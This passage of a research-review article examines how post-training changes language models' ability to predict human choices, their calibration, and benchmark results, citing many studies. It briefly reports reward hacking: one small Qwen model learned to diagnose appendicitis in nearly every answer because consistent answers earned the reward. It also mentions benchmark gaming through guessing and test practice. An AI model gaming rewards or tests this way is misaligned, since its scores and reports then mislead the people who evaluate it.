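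Researchers assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. The researchers gave models the transcripts and measured the probability each model assigned to what the person did next.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families were better at predicting people than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in successive generations of Qwen, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even as the base models improved.

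Post-trained models' loss of variety can explain at most part of why they predict varied human choices poorly, because their single most likely answer was also wrong more often. The gaps were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly overwrites what it had learned about the mistakes people make.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar but more selective loss. They used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model did so in 22.

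The pattern reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models were usually better at predicting choices in single-round games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes models towards predicting what people ought to do. This helps when people behave much as theory recommends, but not once they start to return favors or take revenge.

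Prompt format doesn't explain why post-trained models do worse in longer games. Base models still won about five times as often, whether both models received plain text or both received the chat format. Asking for a prediction of what a human would do didn't help either. In two of the games, base models won that comparison 105 to 3. If post-trained models still have this skill, ordinary prompts don't easily bring it out.

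More training can improve a model's predictions of human behavior, though. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments. It predicted behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model, even on kinds of tasks it hadn't trained on. Most users of an assistant have no reason to want this skill, since they want the right answer rather than the mistake a typical person would make. The loss matters to researchers who use chat models in place of human participants, because the models they find easiest to use often predict behavior less well.

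## Did the cost move into calibration?

A language model's probabilities can also show how confident it is in an answer. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Accuracy scores don't measure calibration. Two models might both answer 90% of questions correctly, but if only one of them is less confident when it is wrong, its users can better judge which answers to check.

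The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the model's confidence is off by 11 points on average.

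A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in this example got 71 questions right. If it had reported 71% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the confidence separates them no better than a coin flip.

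ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model always reports 100% confidence, its ECE equals the share of answers it gets wrong. Its ECE therefore falls whenever it becomes more accurate, even if its reported confidence stays at 100%.

### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of an answer, asking it to state a number, or sampling many answers and counting how often they agree. Token probabilities work well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but less well for open questions, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Counting agreement among samples avoids this problem but requires many more answers. A stated number is easy to get and is the only one of these measures that a chatbot user normally sees.

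In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Anyone who claims that post-training harms calibration therefore needs to specify which kind of confidence they mean.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence of harm concerns token probabilities and comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI gave the base model and the post-trained model the same subset of MMLU questions and plotted the probability each model assigned to options A, B, C and D against how often those options were correct. It reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, about ten times as large. OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts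 calibration significantly".

The error on the model's preferred answers was probably larger than 7.4 points, because the plots cover all four options. If a model gives its preferred option 10 points too much probability, the other three are too low by a total of 10 points, and the average gap across the four is only 5 points. By the same reasoning, an average of 7.4 points suggests that GPT-4 was overconfident in its preferred answers by around 15 points.

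The same report found that RLHF left average exam scores almost unchanged, so accuracy alone didn't reveal this loss. The plot labels the post-trained model "ppo", which suggests that reinforcement learning caused it. But OpenAI published no plot for an intermediate checkpoint, so some of the harm could have come from SFT.

### Why post-training distorts confidence

Pretraining favors well-calibrated models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that if a base model were badly calibrated, there would be an easy way to reduce its training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right. If each question has just one alternative answer, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth) is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training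 should find simple improvements like this, so calibration emerges without being an explicit goal. SFT uses the same kind of loss.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that gives A and B in those proportions is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always gives A is right 70%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though the evidence for A hasn't changed. This sharpening also reduces the variety of a model's answers.

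Preference training adds another distortion, because reward models can favor confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to each. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher number, whether the answer was the good or the bad one in its pair. When the bad answer had the high number and the good answer the low one, the reward models chose the bad answer much more often than before.

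*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that the bias is mainly against expressions of doubt. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. In a separate test, people relied on plain statements 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% of the time, and hedged ones less than 10% of the time. A model trained on this reward would therefore learn to drop its hedges, and people would then rely on its answers almost as often as if they had stressed certainty.

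Test scoring may also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and developers who choose models by score will tend to keep the one that guesses.

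Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering would then raise a model's expected score only when its confidence is above t. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of −1 if it answers (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% sure has an expected score of 0.5.

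They argue from the logic of scoring and did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much the rules matter. They also show that good calibration doesn't prevent false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Post-training that taught a model to say "I don't know" to such questions would make it less faithful to its training text but more useful.

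### What newer experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration by sampling, which shows whether the problem goes beyond multiple-choice questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions.

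When the base models answered directly, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including the small ones. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and they were usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training causes the miscalibration rather than SFT, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

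Reasoning step by step also made even base models, which have had no post-training, underconfident on grade-school mathematics problems. For example, the right answer might appear in 60 of 100 samples while the wrong answers were all different. The most common answer would almost always be right, but the model's measured confidence would be only 60%. The researchers' explanation is that a model can't adjust its confidence in an answer it can't foresee before it starts to reason. Some of the miscalibration in today's reasoning models could therefore come from reasoning itself.

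*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same split between training methods. In Qwen3-4B, SFT reduced calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Reliable confidence is useful for deciding when to look up documents. A model that did so only when its confidence was low got 95% of the possible improvement in accuracy with 58% of the usual lookups.

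Experiments with learned reward models are harder to interpret, because accuracy and confidence change together. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, ran PPO against a preference reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 42.9 to 51.2 points, but its accuracy also fell from 53.7% to 46.8%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose by only about 1.5 points, and the rest of the increase in error came from lower accuracy.

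Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO worsened calibration, but their results differ between two models. For Mistral-7B, the error in stated confidence rose on five of six tests when the model answered directly, though never by more than 1.7 points. For Llama3-8B, it fell in nine of 12 comparisons. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's error fell from 0.437 to 0.257 as its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. A model that always stated complete certainty would have had errors of 0.452 and 0.261 at those accuracies, so Llama3-8B was stating near certainty both before and after PPO. It had become better at mathematics, but its stated confidence was hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 before PPO and 0.52 after.

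### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du et al., July 2026) compared three kinds of training that all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same mathematics problems. The SFT version imitated correct solutions from a stronger model. The reinforcement learning version used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The third version was trained on its own solutions through on-policy distillation from the stronger model.

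The researchers measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next tokens. The first column of results shows how well this measure, taken before the model wrote anything, predicted which problems it would solve. The other columns show accuracy when they sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, first from all the solutions and then from only the most confident 10%.

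| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement learning version's confidence tended to be higher on problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, its confidence was more useful than any other version's. Selecting its most confident solutions raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while doing the same for the SFT and distilled versions lowered it by about 5 points.

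So reinforcement learning doesn't simply destroy a model's information about its own reliability. The measure taken before reasoning depends on a single token and may partly reflect how the model usually opens a solution. The experiment can't show whether any version was overconfident, because AUROC measures only the ranking of answers. Li and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, so their results don't include any effect the developer's earlier post-training had on its confidence.

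### Little data on the leading models

All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and developers publish little that would show whether the largest models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Olmo 3. Each had results from dozens of tests, but none of the reports included calibration. They call the review an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

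They argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, and that reviewers should treat a missing one as a flaw in a paper's methods. This would be fairly easy for multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests, which already record whether each answer is right. It would be harder for essays or advice, where there may be no single correct answer. Until developers do this, GPT-4's plots from 2023 remain unusually direct evidence of how post-training changed a leading model's calibration.

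### How much can developers repair?

The simplest repair is to rescale the probabilities with a temperature, T:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2.5, a confidence of 95% becomes 76%. The most probable answer stays the same, so a model that always gives it loses no accuracy.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested the calibration of a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated at first, but applying the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on several tests. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

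Later methods are more flexible. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on to choose a temperature for each token. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods while keeping the benefits of RLHF. Correction also worked on commercial models. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After the researchers fitted a correction, GPT-4o's calibration error was below 5% on every benchmark tested.

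Rescaling has limits, though. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cautions that a high temperature can make a model systematically underconfident, and that sampling answers at one can reduce accuracy. Temperature also does little to change the wording users read. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models still used emphatic phrases more often than hedges at the highest temperature available.

Asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as a number often gave about half the calibration error of using their token probabilities on question-answering tests. But stated confidence can be very poorly calibrated, especially in small models, unless training rewards accurate confidence.

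Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built such a reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and earns:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that reports 100% confidence gets an average reward of 0.20, while one that reports 60% gets 0.36. Under the ordinary reward, both would average 0.60, so overconfidence would not lower the reward.

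If the researchers had used a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, a model could have earned 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would have earned −0.19 on average. With the Brier score, the same attempt earns an average of 0.25, so the model still has a reason to try.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares ordinary RLVR with their method, RLCR. The other tests cover trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

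| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other tests, it halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large, and slightly improved accuracy.

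The RLVR model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, so it claimed to be certain nearly every time. The base model was little better. Its figures imply an average stated confidence of about 93%, although it got most of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Even if a base model's probabilities are well calibrated, it may not be able to state its confidence accurately.

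RLVR also left useful information in the token probabilities. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. These probabilities were much too high on average, but rescaling can reduce that kind of error.

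One version of RLCR had its own alignment tax. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained one model with SFT on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before applying RLCR. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unrelated tests dropped significantly. They suspect that the SFT caused forgetting, since RLCR without it did not have this effect.

Other repairs keep more of the usual training process. Leng and colleagues kept a preference reward model but changed how confidence affects the reward. Higher stated confidence increases the reward for answers that score above the recent average and reduces it for answers that score below. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, this lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.257 with ordinary PPO to 0.155, and accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.4%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*,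 fine-tune the model after preference training, with calibration error as part of the loss. *Know When You're Wrong* proposes a round of SFT on the model's own answers after reinforcement learning.

### A cost of human feedback?

The loss of calibration comes mainly from rewards that ignore confidence, whether or not people supply them. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model learned from an automatic check of its answers, with no preference data, and still claimed certainty almost every time. RLCR used the same starting model and reinforcement learning algorithm with a different reward and had less than a tenth of the calibration error on HotpotQA, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration.

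Human feedback can make the problem worse, because a preference reward may penalize doubt rather than just ignore it. It can also encourage doubt, as when InstructGPT's training apparently taught the model to hedge. The effect depends on what the raters reward and how well the reward model captures it.

The loss of calibration was there from the start, rather than appearing only after developers had dealt with the losses in reading and translation. The miscalibrated model in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* came from the same 2022 training recipe that had improved the test scores of Anthropic's large models, but the benchmark averages reflected only the improvement.

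## Did changes in benchmarks hide the cost?

Few benchmark tables have ever reported calibration, so its loss was easy to miss. Tables in 2022 did report reading comprehension and translation, but if developers later stopped reporting those tests, the losses OpenAI found in GPT-3 could have continued unnoticed. Scoring methods also affect the results. Under the 2022 rules, a correct answer could lose points for its wording, while many newer tests favor habits that post-training teaches.

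### Which of the 2022 tests are still in use?

Ouyang and colleagues reported results for InstructGPT on ten capability tests. Besides SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag, RTE and French-to-English translation, they used QuAC (answering questions about a paragraph in a conversation), WSC (working out which noun a pronoun refers to), SST (judging whether a short text is positive or negative) and summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. They gave scores for GPT-3 and each post-trained version, so readers could calculate the differences.

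Later reports often left out benchmark scores from either before or after human-feedback training. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 had no benchmark results for the chat models, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave DROP and HellaSwag scores for the base model only. When a report leaves out one set of scores today, it is usually the base model's.

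The tests have changed as well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, included HellaSwag in the first version of its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, but replaced all six of the ranking's tests in June 2024. Kim and colleagues set out in 2026 to measure the alignment tax itself and used none of the four tests that had shown OpenAI's main losses. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026), a paper on training agents to work from a command line, used none of them either.

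| Release or study | Capability tests | Tests kept from SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Reading, common sense, inference, sentiment, translation, summaries | All four |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | MMLU, PopQA, DROP, MATH, HumanEval+, IFEval and others | DROP |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version, 2024 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, MuSR, MATH (hardest level), IFEval | None |
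| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval, GSM8K | None |
| *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, 2026 | Terminal-Bench, τ²-bench, other agent tasks, MATH-500, GSM8K, AIME, ciphers | None |

The last suite is narrower than one for a general assistant would be, but the trend is clear enough. Benchmarks have shifted from short answers about a passage to mathematics, code, checkable instructions and long tasks with tools.

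Researchers had good reasons to change benchmarks. OpenAI argued in 2022 that public language tests did not reflect how customers used its models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of that use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public tasks, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Hugging Face changed its leaderboard partly because some newer models seemed to have been trained on the test questions or very similar ones. Neither reason involved hiding an alignment tax, but a skill can still get worse after researchers stop testing it.

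A newer benchmark suite can also reveal a tax. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) used MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. As the researchers raised the strength of alignment from 0 to 2, the Qwen2.5-7B model's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.4 to 61.1, but its GSM8K score fell from 82.2 to 65.5. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which fits the Llama model's loss of about 2 points on GSM8K much better than the Qwen model's loss of nearly 17.

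### How the 2022 scoring rules treated wordy answers

OpenAI cut off each written answer at the first line break and, on the reading tests, scored what remained by F1:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the expected answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the DROP question about the second-largest age group, the expected answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." The reply contains all three expected words, so recall is 1. Reading tests usually ignore the word "the", which leaves ten words in the reply. Three of them match, so precision is 0.3. F1 is therefore 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46%, even though the answer is correct.

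The line-break rule, which removes everything after the first line, could be even harsher. A model that wrote "Let's compare the groups" and put the answer on the next line would score zero. The same rule helps base models by cutting off the extra questions they often invent after answering.

SQuADv2 has a similar problem. A model that replied "The passage does not mention this" instead of the required "Not in background" would score about 22% on a simple count of matching words.

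A loss that comes from format should shrink when the prompt includes solved examples. The table shows the difference between each 175-billion-parameter model's score and GPT-3's, first without examples and then with them.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | −11.7 / +0.6 | −14.5 / −7.5 | −12.3 / −1.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | −6.6 / −3.9 | −20.6 / −17.8 | −4.5 / +0.2 |
| QuAC (F1) | +2.7 / +3.4 | −8.0 / −9.4 | −1.0 / +1.6 |
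| French to English (BLEU) | −2.0 / −4.9 | −14.8 / −13.4 | −4.6 / −3.2 |

Format explains most of the DROP loss for the models OpenAI offered to customers. Without examples, PPO-ptx scored 15.23 and GPT-3 scored 27.53, but adding examples from four other passages nearly closed the gap. The SFT model trailed GPT-3 by almost 12 points without examples and slightly beat it with them. Training on the labelers' demonstrations had apparently changed how the model answered without making it worse at the task.

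Plain PPO's loss on SQuADv2, by contrast, hardly shrank when the prompt included examples, and its loss on QuAC grew. QuAC is a useful check because its prompts can include earlier questions and answers from the conversation, so even a prompt without separate examples often shows the expected style. Wordiness can't easily explain PPO's result on WSC either, because OpenAI accepted a longer reply if it contained the right noun. PPO still answered 15 fewer of the 104 questions correctly than GPT-3 did with examples in the prompt, though this is a small test.

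Scores rose on summarization, where the expected answer is ordinary prose. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human-written one, rose from 0.196 for GPT-3 to 0.227 for PPO. But the paper reports identical scores for news articles and Reddit posts across all twelve models, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

### Practicing for the test

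Newer benchmarks can instead be biased against base models. Many require a model to reason at length, follow formatting instructions and end with a clear answer, which base models have had less training to do.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training data. A model that has practiced on thousands of grade-school word problems has trained on the test task, but it is contaminated only if those problems included test questions from GSM8K itself. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes a similar distinction but treats heavy practice as another way to deceive an evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics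 in Mexico City.

To measure its effect, they tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the compute used for pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

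They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance. They also recreated the advantage by fine-tuning only the older models, which then scored about 9 points higher than their original versions on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference again.

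Results on HellaSwag show that contamination was probably not the main cause. In the usual version, a model is scored by the probabilities it assigns to four endings, the method OpenAI used in 2022. Newer and older models differed by only about 1 point on that version. When models had to pick a letter from the same endings listed as options A to D, the newer ones scored 11 points higher. Memorized answers should have helped in both versions, but practice with multiple-choice questions would help only in the second.

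Prompt format may also help explain why RLHF lowered GPT-3's HellaSwag score but raised the scores of Anthropic's largest models, whose prompts listed the answer options. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published results in both formats, so this remains a guess.

The findings also held across 36 chat models. The newer ones had an advantage of about 6 points on MMLU and 15 on GSM8K, which largely disappeared once all the models had equal training for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers of early chat models such as Llama 2 Chat cared mainly about human preference, and only later made benchmark scores an explicit goal of post-training. If so, some of the apparent disappearance of the alignment tax after 2023 comes from training for the tests rather than from less damage by preference training.

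Equal practice reduced the newer base models' advantage by only about a third on MMLU-Pro and a fifth on the hardest MATH problems. The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since most practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro's have ten. When MMLU-Pro's questions were cut to four options, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

### How much is contamination?

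An individual model's scores can be hard to believe. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) mention a 1-billion-parameter model called Benchmaxx, which scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best model built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, but used the example to argue against judging what is possible from the single highest score.

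For leading models, they looked for contamination on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. They used scores on MATH-500, an older test, to predict AIME scores, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted:

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the competition, otherwise 0)

The logit function stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. If newer models had learned the AIME answers from their training data, γ should be positive. It was positive across 90 models, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This is no clear sign of contamination, though it doesn't rule out a modest amount. The result also doesn't apply to MATH-500, which was public before any of the models came out.

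Developers can check their own data more directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. Such a check can find copied or paraphrased problems, but it isn't meant to find different problems of the same type. Removing all of those would defeat the purpose of the training.

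### Base and tuned models after equal practice

The comparison between older and newer models doesn't directly show how much practice inflates the gains from post-training. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave base models and their fine-tuned versions the same preparation. First, they ran reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which taught the model the format. Then they had the model answer each test question 32 times and rewarded the most common answer, without using the correct one.

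In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points higher than the base model, but the gap almost vanished after this preparation. The table shows a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model and Oat-Zero-3B, a version of that model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, prepared | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, prepared |
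|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

A base model that could solve almost no problems would not reach 40% after learning from one labeled example and its own guesses. The published score of 0.6% evidently measured something other than mathematical ability.

Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half to check whether the models had simply adapted to the test questions. The two sets of scores were nearly the same.

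The experiment shows that a short course of post-training can achieve most of what these longer ones did. It doesn't show that post-training adds nothing, because the preparation given to the "base" model was itself post-training, with 300 steps of reinforcement learning in its second stage. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also kept a consistent lead, which fits earlier evidence that learning from a stronger model can add ability. Their lead might have been larger if Wang and Heckel had not capped answers at 3,072 tokens, since such models often reason for much longer.

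Unfamiliar tests can understate the ability of tuned models too. On a benchmark of hospital cases, preparation raised the accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B-it, which Google had already instruction-tuned, from 69.4% to 86%. A low score on an unusual test after post-training may therefore overstate how much ability a model has lost. The method can fail, though. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labeled example, one small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because consistent answers were enough to earn the reward.

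### Modern models on older kinds of tests

No leading laboratory appears to have published matched base and post-trained scores for a current model on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation. The evidence from open models is partial. DROP scores fell in one Tülu 3 model after DPO and rose in another. Gnani.AI's model improved at English reading after reinforcement learning, but it could be compared only with its SFT checkpoint, not its base model.

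Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including 24 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, on 24 benchmarks. Three of these benchmarks, HellaSwag, RTE and SST, were in OpenAI's 2022 suite. On each benchmark, they tested every model as released and again after fine-tuning it on that benchmark's training questions.

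Their results for Natural Questions, where a model writes short answers to factual questions, look much like the format problem in DROP. The table gives the ranks of five pairs among the 61 models, with 1 the best.

| Pair | As released: base / instruct | After equal fine-tuning: base / instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 / 17 | 1 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 / 24 | 3 / 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 / 15 | 5 / 9 |
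| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 / 9 | 6 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 / 25 | 13 / 22 |

Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, tested as released, ranked below a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model. Fine-tuning on other questions moved it up to fourth place, so most of the apparent loss came from how it answered rather than from lost knowledge.

A small loss may remain. After equal fine-tuning, the base model still ranked above its instruction-tuned version in 22 of the 24 pairs. Many of these differences are only one or two places and could be due to chance, and ranks don't show how many points separate two models. But if post-training did no lasting harm to this skill, the base model should have ranked higher in only about half the pairs.

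Other comparisons also tend to favor base models. In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024), the base version of Llama 2 13B outscored the instruction-tuned version on English tests after both had the same fine-tuning. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six pairs of base and chat models on specialist knowledge, using a measure designed to work for both, and found that the base models generally did better. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored lower in every subject after instruction tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B declined less and sometimes improved.

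Zhang, Jin and colleagues used far more models, about 5,000 from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 2,000 that they tested themselves, but their results are less informative about a tax. Post-training brought large gains on IFEval and the hardest MATH problems and much smaller ones on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR. These are the leaderboard's newer tests and include none of the four from 2022. The researchers also compared each base model with the best model anyone had built on it, because they wanted to know how good a post-trained model can be. Their leaderboard data include 633 models built on Llama 3 8B alone, and the best of that many could beat the base model even if post-training had made most of the others worse.

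### What a fair test would hold fixed

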